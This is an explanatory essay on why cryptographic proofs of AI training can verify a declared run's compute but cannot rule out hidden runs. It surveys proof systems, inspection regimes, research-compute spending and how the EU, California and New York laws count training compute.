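# Why cryptographic proofs cannot bound total training compute or rule out unlogged runs

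## What a proof about a training run establishes

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model, measured in FLOP, or single floating-point operations such as a multiplication or an addition. Lawmakers have tied obligations to it because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a United States executive order of 2023 used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. Enforcement in both cases depends on figures that developers report about themselves, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang pointed out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026).

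Cryptographers have worked on more reliable ways to check compliance than self-reporting. A Prover, which may be a company under a law or a state under a treaty, must show a Verifier that it complies with a rule. A cryptographic proof can convince the Verifier that a particular training run produced a particular model, without the Prover handing over the model or the data. But the proof covers only that run, while a limit on total training compute covers all the computing that went into a model or a developer's models.

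### Counting the compute of one run

For a language model the compute of a single run is easy to estimate. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations for every parameter (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets): one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

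C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the same figure from Meta's report. The rule leaves out some smaller computations. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, N counts only the parameters used for each token.

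### Commitments and guarantees

A proof about training starts with commitments. A commitment is a short fingerprint of some data, usually a hash: a function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files that give the same string. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, ask two things of a commitment. It must be binding, so that a Prover cannot later open it to different data. It must also be hiding, so that the Verifier learns nothing from it beyond what the Prover chooses to open. (A bare hash of guessable data fails the second test, so Provers mix in a random number.)

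For a large dataset, the Prover also builds a Merkle tree. It hashes every item, then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. To show later that a document belongs to the dataset, the Prover reveals only the hashes along one branch, about thirty for a billion documents.

The notion of a zero-knowledge proof of training dates from 2023, when Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, set out what such a proof has to guarantee:

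- Soundness: a Prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. In their definition, the false statement would be a model other than the one that the stated algorithm yields from the committed data and randomness.
- Honest acceptance: a Verifier accepts the proof of a Prover who trained as stated. Cryptographers usually call this property completeness, which invites confusion with the completeness of a declaration, meaning that the declaration leaves nothing out. The two are unrelated.
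- Zero knowledge: the Verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else. The formal test is that someone who knew none of the Prover's secrets could have produced a transcript that looks the same.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, calculated about 127 bits of security for one recent system. "Negligible" here therefore means a chance of very roughly one in 10³⁸, far smaller than any physical inspection regime achieves.

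In most existing systems, proofs of training conceal the data and the weights but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the procedure is exposed because it is written into the Verifier's checking program. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would conceal it by having the Prover commit to the procedure too.

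### From a training run to a proof

Before training, the Prover publishes commitments to the data, the starting weights and the training procedure, which includes the architecture, batch size, learning rate, weight-update rule and number of steps. Training also uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the data. Either the Prover commits to the seed that generates them, or the Verifier supplies it. Garg and colleagues mention the second option as a way to stop the Prover from picking a convenient seed.

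The Prover then trains the model. At each step, it computes new weights from the current weights and a batch of data, and it either keeps the intermediate values or can recompute them.

Proving an update is the hard part. The Prover rewrites the whole step as equations over a finite field, where arithmetic on whole numbers wraps around at a large prime. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the standard tool, the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round the Prover sends a low-degree polynomial, and the Verifier replies with a random number at which both evaluate it. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a Prover who sends a wrong polynomial passes the round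 by luck with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. Many systems use fields with around 2²⁵⁶ elements. For functions that are hard to express in this arithmetic, such as exponentials, the Prover instead shows that every input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table.

Each step must also start from the weights that the previous step produced. The commitment to the weights at the end of one step serves as the commitment at the start of the next, so a Prover cannot substitute other weights between them. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system in which the Prover also folds each new proof into the previous one. However many steps the run has had, the Prover holds a single 1.36-megabyte proof covering all of them, and the Verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second.

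Finally, the Prover publishes the proof with a commitment to the finished weights. The Prover and Verifier don't need to interact live, because the Prover can hash its own earlier messages to generate the challenges the Verifier would otherwise choose at random.

Written out, the statement that the Verifier accepts is this:

> There exist data, a seed and weights w₀, w₁, …, wₙ such that the data, the seed and w₀ match the commitments made at the start, wₙ matches the commitment to the finished model, and at every step t the stated procedure turns wₜ and the batch dₜ into wₜ₊₁.

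A proof about a training run establishes that there exist data and intermediate weights such that the stated procedure yields the stated final weights. Cryptography generally uses this "there exist" form for statements about secrets, and the literature on training keeps it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, defines soundness to mean that if the Verifier accepts, then with overwhelming probability there exist batches, intermediate values and optimizer states that satisfy the training program. The statement requires only that consistent secret values exist, and it does not cover anything else the Prover's computers did. This omission becomes the central difficulty once a rule concerns more than one run.

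A proof of training can rigorously bound the compute of the run it describes if compute is part of the statement being proved. In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the Prover commits in advance to a maximum number of FLOP for the run. Each step's proof adds that step's FLOP to a running total, and the Verifier rejects any proof whose total exceeds the maximum. This requires one addition and one comparison per step.

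A proof about a training run can bound the run's compute only if it proves the training steps themselves. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) report in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that existing protocols prove the entire iterative process, so the Prover's work grows with the number of iterations. They instead prove that the final weights lie close to an optimum. This may be a good tradeoff for someone who cares about model quality, but a Verifier who wants to know how much computing took place would lose the step count and the bound that depends on it.

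### Checking by re-running samples

Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, is an older approach that takes much less computation. The Prover keeps a transcript of the settings, the random seed, the data in order, and the weights at regular intervals. The Verifier picks some of those intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights at the start of each, and compares the result with the saved weights at the end. The Verifier has to allow some tolerance because graphics processors (GPUs) do not always add numbers in the same order, and the order affects rounding. Other researchers soon forged transcripts that passed early versions of the check.

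If the Verifier re-runs each update with probability p and the Prover falsified k of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1%, a single false update goes undetected 99% of the time, while 300 false updates all go undetected about 5% of the time. Xia and colleagues therefore class this kind of replay as giving statistical, not cryptographic, guarantees. The Verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the data and weights it re-runs. A zero-knowledge proof removes both requirements, but the Prover must do the extra computation to generate it.

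### How large a run anyone can prove today

Proving a training run takes a lot of computing resources. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call proving training substantially harder than proving inference (the running of a finished model), because training is long, partly random and far more complex. Xia and colleagues say the demands are high partly because AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, whereas proofs often need numbers about 256 bits wide. The Prover also has to account for every intermediate value. To prove one light fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, it allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it can run on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handles the layers one at a time.

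Early systems handled only small models. Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, on 262,144 records. Kaizen and *zkDL* (2023) moved on to neural networks of about 10 million parameters. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports under a second per update for *zkDL* and 22 minutes per iteration for Kaizen, though Liang and colleagues quote about 15 minutes for Kaizen. Such comparisons are only indicative, because papers use different hardware, security levels and input sizes. Still, at 22 minutes each, proving 100,000 iterations would take more than four years.

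Proofs became feasible for larger models through low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the existing model unchanged. Liao and colleagues' system, since renamed VeriLoRA, can prove a step of this fine-tuning for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but proving the step takes about a thousand times longer than running it. If the same ratio held for a $100 million pretraining run, the proof would cost something like $100 billion. Verification can also take substantial time, and Xia and colleagues measured it in this system at 14–31% of the proving time.

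Two papers from autumn 2026 report figures that look far better, but both need careful reading. Despite its name, *zkLLMPoT* proves a finished model's score on test sequences, not the training run that produced it. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses the sequences, and the trainer proves the score. Liang and colleagues say they leave out the backward pass and the update rule, and that proving the full process would take a prohibitive amount of computation for models of this type. They calculated their times by timing each operation they covered separately on synthetic numbers and adding the results.

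*Training Witnesses* covers pretraining, at up to 2 billion parameters, but it builds on proof-of-learning. At every update the trainer's machine records fingerprints of the data, the weights and the optimizer's state in a chain of hashes, and the system replays about 1% of updates at random. The fingerprint of the weights is new, and it takes little enough compute to record at every update. Liu and Sharma prove that any change to the weights that preserves this fingerprint must alter many parameters, which a replay can expose. In their experiments the system caught nearly every data manipulation large enough to matter. The fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machine, though a state with a good intelligence service might well be able to.

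| Work | What the Verifier can check | Model size | Cost to the Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | The whole run | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | About 70 minutes for a run of about 1 second |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | The whole run | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per iteration |
| Liao and colleagues | One low-rank fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes per step, about 1,000 times the plain step |
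| Liu and Sharma | A recorded run, with about 1% of updates replayed | 100 million–2 billion | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Liang and colleagues | One evaluation of a finished model | 1.1–1.5 billion; 13 billion | 41–59 seconds; 131 seconds |

Nothing in the table is a cryptographic proof of a complete pretraining run for a large language model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think one is possible, and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months to develop and would slow training by a single-digit percentage. An earlier analysis had put the overhead at about 500,000-fold. Most of the reduction in overhead comes from committing to intermediate values during training and proving only randomly chosen pieces afterwards. For instance, checking 4,605 random entries of a matrix has only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the entries.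 Their scheme would also prove the floating-point arithmetic that the GPU performed, whereas earlier systems prove a fixed-point approximation of it. The scheme is still a design with thirteen open problems, and it does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centers. No known law rules it out, but 36 months looks optimistic by the standards of cryptographic engineering.

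Suppose, then, that the engineers succeed completely. A Verifier who holds a perfect proof of training knows the following:

- The committed model has these weights and no others.
- They came from this procedure, with the stated architecture, settings and update rule.
- The run used this committed data, in the stated order, and started from the committed starting weights, whatever the history of those weights may be.
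- The run took this number of steps. Together with the batch size and the size of the model, that fixes N and D, and so the FLOP of the run.

From here on, we assume that every Prover can produce such a proof for a run of any size, with no overhead, and that nobody can forge one.

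## Why no such proof can show that nothing else was trained

Even with a perfect proof of one training run, a Verifier cannot enforce a limit on total training compute without knowing that the Prover trained nothing else. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, encouraged responsible companies to publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs, but noted that this would not prove they "hadn't also" trained undisclosed models. Replacing the transcripts with perfect cryptographic proofs would not solve this problem, because the Verifier could not tell from the proofs alone whether the Prover had also trained other models.

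### Two worlds with the same messages

In the one-run world, the Prover commits to a single training run, carries it out and proves it. In the two-run world, the Prover does exactly the same and also trains a second model on machines the Verifier never observes. The second run may be ten times larger than the first.

The Verifier receives the same messages in both worlds. The commitments match, because the Prover computes them from the same data, seed and starting weights. If the protocol lets the Verifier send random challenges, the Prover answers them from the files of the declared run, which are also the same. The Verifier can even ask outright whether there was another run, and the Prover will say no both times. Some messages depend on random numbers, so two executions of the protocol rarely agree bit for bit, but every possible exchange is equally likely in the two worlds. It follows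 that

Pr(Verifier accepts | one run) = Pr(Verifier accepts | two runs)

Suppose a protocol relies only on the Prover's messages to prove the statement "there was no other run". Honest acceptance requires the probability on the left to be at least 1 − δ, where δ is the highest allowed chance of rejecting an honest Prover. Soundness requires the probability on the right to be at most ε, the highest allowed chance of accepting a false statement. Since the two probabilities are equal, δ + ε is at least 1, so the two error limits cannot both be small. For example, a protocol that rejects at most 1% of honest Provers must accept a Prover with a hidden run at least 99% of the time.

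Stronger cryptography does not help. To break an ordinary proof, a Prover has to do something infeasible, such as finding two files with the same hash. In the two-run world, the Prover gives a valid proof of a true statement, so it has nothing to forge. Longer hashes, more rounds of questions or a Verifier with unlimited computing power would still leave the two probabilities equal.

Mathematicians often prove negatives, so "you can't prove a negative", as this limit is sometimes put, is too broad. They can prove that a number has no divisors other than 1 and itself, for example, because the number fixes the set of candidates. A zero-knowledge proof can show only that something exists, which in the notation of Liang and colleagues is a secret w that satisfies a relation R with a public statement x. Whether such a w exists depends only on x and R. Because x is the same string of commitments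 and settings in the two worlds, no choice of R can make the statement true in one and false in the other. Whether there was another run depends on what happened in data centers, and x does not determine that.

The formal definitions written specifically for training have the same limit. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines an attack as one in which a Prover who trained weights W\* on a dataset D\* tries to get the Verifier to accept some other dataset D as the source of W\*. It also requires uniqueness, meaning that the Prover cannot find a second dataset that would honestly lead to W\*. Both conditions concern the history of one model, so a Prover who reports the true data for W\* but does not disclose another model has not attacked the protocol under this definition.

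The argument assumes that the Verifier learns only from the Prover's messages, and that the Prover can send the same messages whether or not the hidden run takes place. A remedy could therefore come from a sensor, an inspector or an informant, any of which can give the Verifier information from outside those messages. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognize a related need for an independent witness in their own design. Without one, they write, every commitment comes from the trainer, who could invent consistent commitments for computations that never took place. They therefore have the auditor install taps, which record hashes of the traffic on the cables between servers. A tap provides evidence only about the cluster it is attached to.

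The design would also let a Prover promise in advance that a run contains no reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. The proof would establish this for the committed run, but the Prover could still copy the finished weights to other machines and do the reinforcement learning there.

It is easier to show that no other training took place when the Verifier knows which machines to check. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols that test a data center's workloads for compartmentalization, a property that the paper argues inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. If so, passing the test would rule out frontier training in that data center, but the Verifier would still have to know about all the others. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust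 AI Compute Verification* separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. Physical monitors capture evidence of what the chips did, and zero-knowledge proofs are one candidate for evaluating that evidence later without exposing the Prover's secrets.

### How much a valid proof should change the Verifier's mind

Few Verifiers expect certainty, so it is fair to ask whether a proof might at least reduce suspicion of a hidden run. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose the Verifier starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a hidden run. A Prover with a hidden run can produce a valid proof of the declared run with certainty, and so can a Prover without one. After seeing the proof, the Verifier should think the chance is

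(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 20%

Now suppose the Verifier carries out a physical check that would catch a hidden run 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden run falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 4.8%

Evidence is informative about whether anything else was trained only to the extent that it is more likely in one case than in the other. A perfect proof of training is equally likely in both cases, so even a mediocre inspection is more informative. The table gives further cases, each with a starting probability of 20%.

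| Evidence | Likelihood with a hidden run | Likelihood without one | Chance of a hidden run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof of the declared run | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| The check finds nothing | 20% | 100% | 5% |
| Two independent checks find nothing | 4% | 100% | 1% |
| A check with 10% false alarms finds nothing | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| A check with 10% false alarms raises an alarm | 80% | 10% | 67% |

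False alarms hardly affect how reassuring it is to find nothing, but they make an alarm hard to act on. In the last row, one in three accused Provers is innocent.

While proofs are voluntary and expensive, submitting one may count in a developer's favor, because honest developers may be more likely to do so. But Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a Prover who breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and such a Prover will submit whatever an honest one would. Once a law or treaty makes proofs compulsory, the Verifier learns much only from a refusal. Compulsory proofs could even give the Verifier more reason to suspect undeclared runs, because a Prover who still intends to cheat but can no longer lie about its declared run has more reason to cheat in an undeclared one.

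### Why counting proved steps does not cap the total

A proof of training fixes the number of FLOP in the declared run, so it is tempting to treat it as partial progress towards a bound on the total. Write T for the developer's total training compute, P for the compute it has proved and R for the rest:

T = P + R

The Verifier knows P, the proved compute, but knows only that R, the unproved compute, cannot be negative. The total, T, could therefore be P or any larger amount. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer proves a run the size of Llama 3.1's, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it could use another 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay within the limit. The Verifier cannot tell from the proof whether the developer used none of that or a hundred times as much.

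More proofs don't help, because each one raises P, and therefore the minimum value of T, without setting a maximum. In principle, proofs of training can show that a developer exceeded a limit on total compute, but they can never show that it stayed within the limit, which is all a Prover wants to show.

The same applies to the FLOP ceiling that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues build into their proofs. Their counter starts at the first step of the committed run and follows that run's chain of commitments. A developer that wants more compute can start another chain with its own ceiling, or train without any chain.

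Even the lower bound assumes that the Prover had no way to obtain the intermediate weights with less computation, because the proof does not establish how the Prover obtained them. In an extreme case, if the learning rate is zero and every batch is the same, each step is an exact copy of the one before, so the Prover can do the arithmetic once and list the result a million times. A Verifier who can see the settings would reject such a run, but a scheme that conceals the settings has to exclude it explicitly.

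Faster matrix multiplication is a less obvious shortcut. The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D assumes that the computer multiplies matrices in the schoolbook way. Strassen's algorithm, known since 1969, uses seven block multiplications where the schoolbook method needs eight, and engineers can apply it recursively for larger savings. A proof that reproduces the exact rounding of every operation would mostly exclude this shortcut, since adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. In general, though, T ≥ P holds only if nobody can reach the same weights with substantially less work.

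Choi and colleagues mention model providers who exaggerate how much data they used. Overstating training becomes a way to cheat when a Verifier subtracts proved work from a known capacity, because an inflated P could then hide other computing.

### Logs, combined proofs and deployment rules

An obvious response is to demand a complete record, and cryptographers have good tools for checking records. In an append-only log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing or deleting an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who holds the latest hash can detect the change. The Prover can also give a non-membership proof, which shows that an item is missing from a set. It sorts the items, builds a Merkle tree over them, and reveals two neighboring items, one smaller than the item in question and one larger. If the eighth item is 41 and the ninth is 57, then 50 is not in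 the set.

In Liu and Sharma's scheme, a Verifier can check that a recorded run did not use a given training sample. Their soundness theorem limits the chance that the Verifier accepts a record containing k or more invalid updates. Because k counts only updates in the record, a second training run that the Prover never recorded does not increase it.

A non-membership proof shows only that the log has no entry for a model, not that the model doesn't exist. In the two-run world, the Prover could truthfully prove that the log contains no trace of the second model, and that missing entry is the violation. Logs are still useful if a leak or an inspection turns up an unfamiliar model, because the log will show that the Prover never declared it, and the Prover cannot insert a backdated entry. The log can therefore help the Verifier make the case, but only after the model has been found by other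 means.

Alternatively, a company could prove all of its runs together. It would commit to a list of runs, prove each one, and prove that their total FLOP is below the limit. The methods that fold many training steps into one short proof could do the same for many runs. But the proof would cover only the runs on the list, which the company writes itself. A company with a hidden run can submit the same list as a company without one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version that would avoid this problem by requiring a developer's workload receipts to add up to the total capacity of its data centers. The capacity figure would then have to come from outside the proof.

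A regulator might also try to make hidden runs worthless instead of looking for them, by allowing developers to deploy only models with a valid proof of training. Xia and colleagues describe proofs of inference, which show that a committed model produced a given output, so a customer could in principle confirm that a product runs on the approved model. Such a rule would be effective against a company that trains models to sell access to them. It might deter many hidden runs and so lower the suspicion that a Verifier should start with.

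But a model can be valuable without any customers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that checks on public AI products would miss large non-public uses, such as disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks and unsafe research and development. A developer could also use a hidden model to write code or run experiments, and a state could give one to its intelligence services.

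The regulator could extend the rule to internal use. Cankaya's list of rules that rival states might agree on includes one requiring approval before any AI system is deployed, even if it never leaves the developer. But to enforce this, the Verifier would have to know what the developer's internal machines are running, including any the developer has not mentioned. This is the original problem again, and it may now be harder because, as Shavit notes, a model's owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, whereas large-scale training needs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

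### Four things a Verifier has to establish

If the Prover's messages are not enough, the Verifier needs a list of what else to check. Baker and colleagues provide one. They started from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and adapted it to AI chips. Provers first declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The Verifier then has to establish that the declarations are correct and acceptable, and that they leave nothing out. Baker and colleagues divide this into four subgoals:

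| Subgoal | What the Verifier has to establish | What a perfect proof of training contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared uses are accurate | Settles the matter for declared training runs |
| 1B | Declared uses comply with the rules | Settles the matter for rules that the proof can express, such as a FLOP ceiling on a run |
| 2A | Known clusters have no undeclared uses | Nothing by itself, though proved work can help to explain a known capacity |
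| 2B | There are no undeclared clusters | Nothing |

The four subgoals are logically sufficient together, because if every declared use complies with the rules and there are no undeclared uses, then every use complies. The guarantee covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. Any doubt about a subgoal also weakens the guarantee, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier might accept 90% confidence.

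Cryptographic proofs belong almost entirely in the first half of the table, and they don't cover all of it. Subgoal 1A includes inference and non-AI work as well as training. If a Prover declares that a cluster was used for climate modeling in March, a proof about a training run does not help the Verifier confirm that claim. Proofs of inference or general computation could in principle fill that gap.

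To show that nothing else was trained, the Verifier needs evidence about chips and buildings. It meets subgoal 2A by accounting for the computing in declared data centers, and subgoal 2B by tracking chips and searching for undeclared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes between affirmative claims (that certain chips were busy with a specific other task) and negative claims (for instance, that their connections were too slow for them to take part in a large training run). A proof of training can support an affirmative claim if something physical ties the proof to particular chips.

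Baker and colleagues derive a weakest-link rule from this structure. A Prover only has to get past one subgoal to hide a violation, and a rational Prover will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. The overall chance of detection is therefore roughly the lowest of the four. Suppose the chances are 99% for 1A, 90% for 1B, 60% for 2A and 30% for 2B. The regime would then catch a careful cheat about 30% of the time. Perfect proofs of training would raise 1A to 100% but leave the overall chance at 30%. Better searches for undeclared clusters that raised 2B to 50% would also raise the overall chance to 50%. A Verifier who initially put the probability of a violation at 20% and found nothing would then lower it to about 11%, instead of 15%.

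The rule applies between subgoals, but within a single subgoal, independent methods reinforce each other. Two independent searches that would each find a secret cluster 30% of the time together have a 51% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of verification, including security features in the chips, network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programs.

Baker and colleagues also give two reasons to treat the rule as an approximation. First, the least detectable route may be so expensive, for example if it requires building a secret data center, that a Prover prefers a route with a greater risk of detection. Second, a Prover may spread a violation over several subgoals, for example by doing half of a hidden run in unexplained time at a declared data center and the other half at a small undeclared one. Each half might be too small to count as large-scale,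 so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each part at half the threshold for the whole. If a Prover splits a run in two, at least one of the pieces will then be large enough to count.

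## Discarded experiments and the meaning of total training compute

Much of the computing that a proof of training leaves out involves no deception. AI developers run many experiments before and during a model's training and discard most of the results. Whether these experiments count toward "total training compute" depends on the rule, and the main laws on frontier AI use a narrower measure.

### What happens around a final run

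Engineers cannot calculate in advance which settings will work best for a large model, so they train a series of small models and extrapolate from them. They also run ablations, in which they change only one component, such as the mix of training data, and compare the results. Some trials are large, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a big one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list two other uses of compute before a release: generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases.

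Academic projects follow the same pattern on a small scale, and a few publish the figures. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper about language models that pass text through the same layers several times, reports experiments that took about 3,700 GPU-hours. The researchers spent about 7,000 more on variants and tests that they left out of the paper. Almost two-thirds of the project's computing therefore contributed to the published results only by helping the researchers decide what to try next.

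A proof about released weights need not include experiments on other models, because they are not part of the chain of weights it covers. It can also omit a failed stretch of the same run. If training goes wrong at step 50,000, the engineers might return to the weights they saved at step 45,000, lower the learning rate and carry on. The chain for the finished model would then go from step 45,000 into the new branch, leaving out the 5,000 abandoned steps.

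Early commitments help a little. If the Prover committed to the learning rate before training, it can change it only by making a new commitment, and the Verifier will notice the restart. But the Prover can do trial runs without any commitments, and commit only when it has found settings that work. A random seed from the Verifier would force the Prover to carry out the final run afresh, but would not reveal the trial runs.

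Reinforcement learning adds more branches, because a developer may start several runs from the same pretrained weights, with different tasks or rewards, and keep the best result. Suppose pretraining takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each of eight reinforcement-learning runs takes 10²⁵ FLOP. The proof for the released model covers pretraining and one of those runs, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the developer has used 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

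A successful trial also includes wasted compute, because the model makes many attempts at each task and the developer may train on only some of them. Generating a token takes about a third as many FLOP as training on it (2N against 6N). If the developer keeps one attempt in ten and all attempts are equally long, there are 20N FLOP of generation for every 6N FLOP of training. A proof that covers the chosen attempts only as ordinary training data would count 6 of every 26 FLOP, or 23%. The rule can require the proof to cover generation too, but whoever writes the rule has to anticipate this.

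### How much computing goes into experiments

The best-known example of a narrow count is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the official run as follows, in hours on Nvidia H800 chips:

| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 |
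| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. Many commentators took this figure as the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek stated in the same passage that the figure excluded earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data.

Outsiders could check DeepSeek's official figure reasonably well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses the model's design and the amount of training data to estimate that training should have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is close to what DeepSeek reported. The figure is therefore probably right for the run it describes, but the calculation does not show how much computing DeepSeek used beforehand.

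Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, has estimated both parts for OpenAI. It started from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training in 2024 and recorded another $1 billion for research computing, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in all. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures were partly projections. Epoch AI then estimated that the final runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced over roughly the same period, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million.

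Denain and Wu later repeated the analysis for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. The fourth column gives their results, and the last column is a rough conversion from money to FLOP.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Final runs, share of spending | Final runs, possible share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
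| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 20% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 41% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 25% |

The conversion matters because, as Denain and Wu point out, a dollar spent on experiments probably buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent on a final run. Chips stand idle between experiments, jobs fail, and engineers stop to debug. If final runs make up a share s of spending and use a fraction u of the chips' peak speed, while experiments use a fraction v, then the share of FLOP that goes into final runs is

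s × u / (s × u + (1 − s) × v)

The last column assumes u is 35% and v is 15%. Even with this generous correction, all three companies would have used most of their arithmetic for something other than the final runs of released models.

The MiniMax figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share of spending falls to about 12%. For 2026, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure, but does not divide it between final runs and experiments.

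If DeepSeek's official run made up a similar share of its research spending, its full computing bill would have been between $25 million and $58 million. But the share may well depend on how close a developer is to the frontier. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work and skip many experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

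### What the laws count

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to a model's cumulative training compute. According to one of the Act's recitals, this covers activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The recital does not mention abandoned runs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's lifecycle at its large pretraining run, which suggests that the small trials before it do not count, although a strict reader could argue that an ablation is meant to enhance the model that follows it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so an abandoned model creates no obligations of its own.

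California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The definition mentions neither synthetic data nor discarded experiments. An unfinished run can still matter, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold.

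The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, came closer to using a total for each developer. It would have applied to companies that had spent over $100 million in aggregate on computing to train frontier models. The amended act replaces this test with one for annual revenue above $500 million and largely follows California's approach to compute.

| Law | Threshold | Fine-tuning | Synthetic data | Abandoned runs | Sum |
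|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned, probably excluded | Per model |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Per model |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Per model |

The compute that a proof of training covers is therefore closer to what these laws count than one might expect from the spending figures. A proof that included pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would cover nearly all the compute that California counts for a declared model, if it also included the training of any earlier model the developer built on. For the EU's count, it would also have to include synthetic data generation.

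Whether the laws are right to ignore experiments depends on what a threshold is for. If it is a rough measure of how capable one model is, failed runs matter little, and counting them could discourage careful testing. But someone who wants to slow down AI development as a whole has good reason to count them, because developers find better methods through experiments. A discarded model also remains usable until somebody deletes it.

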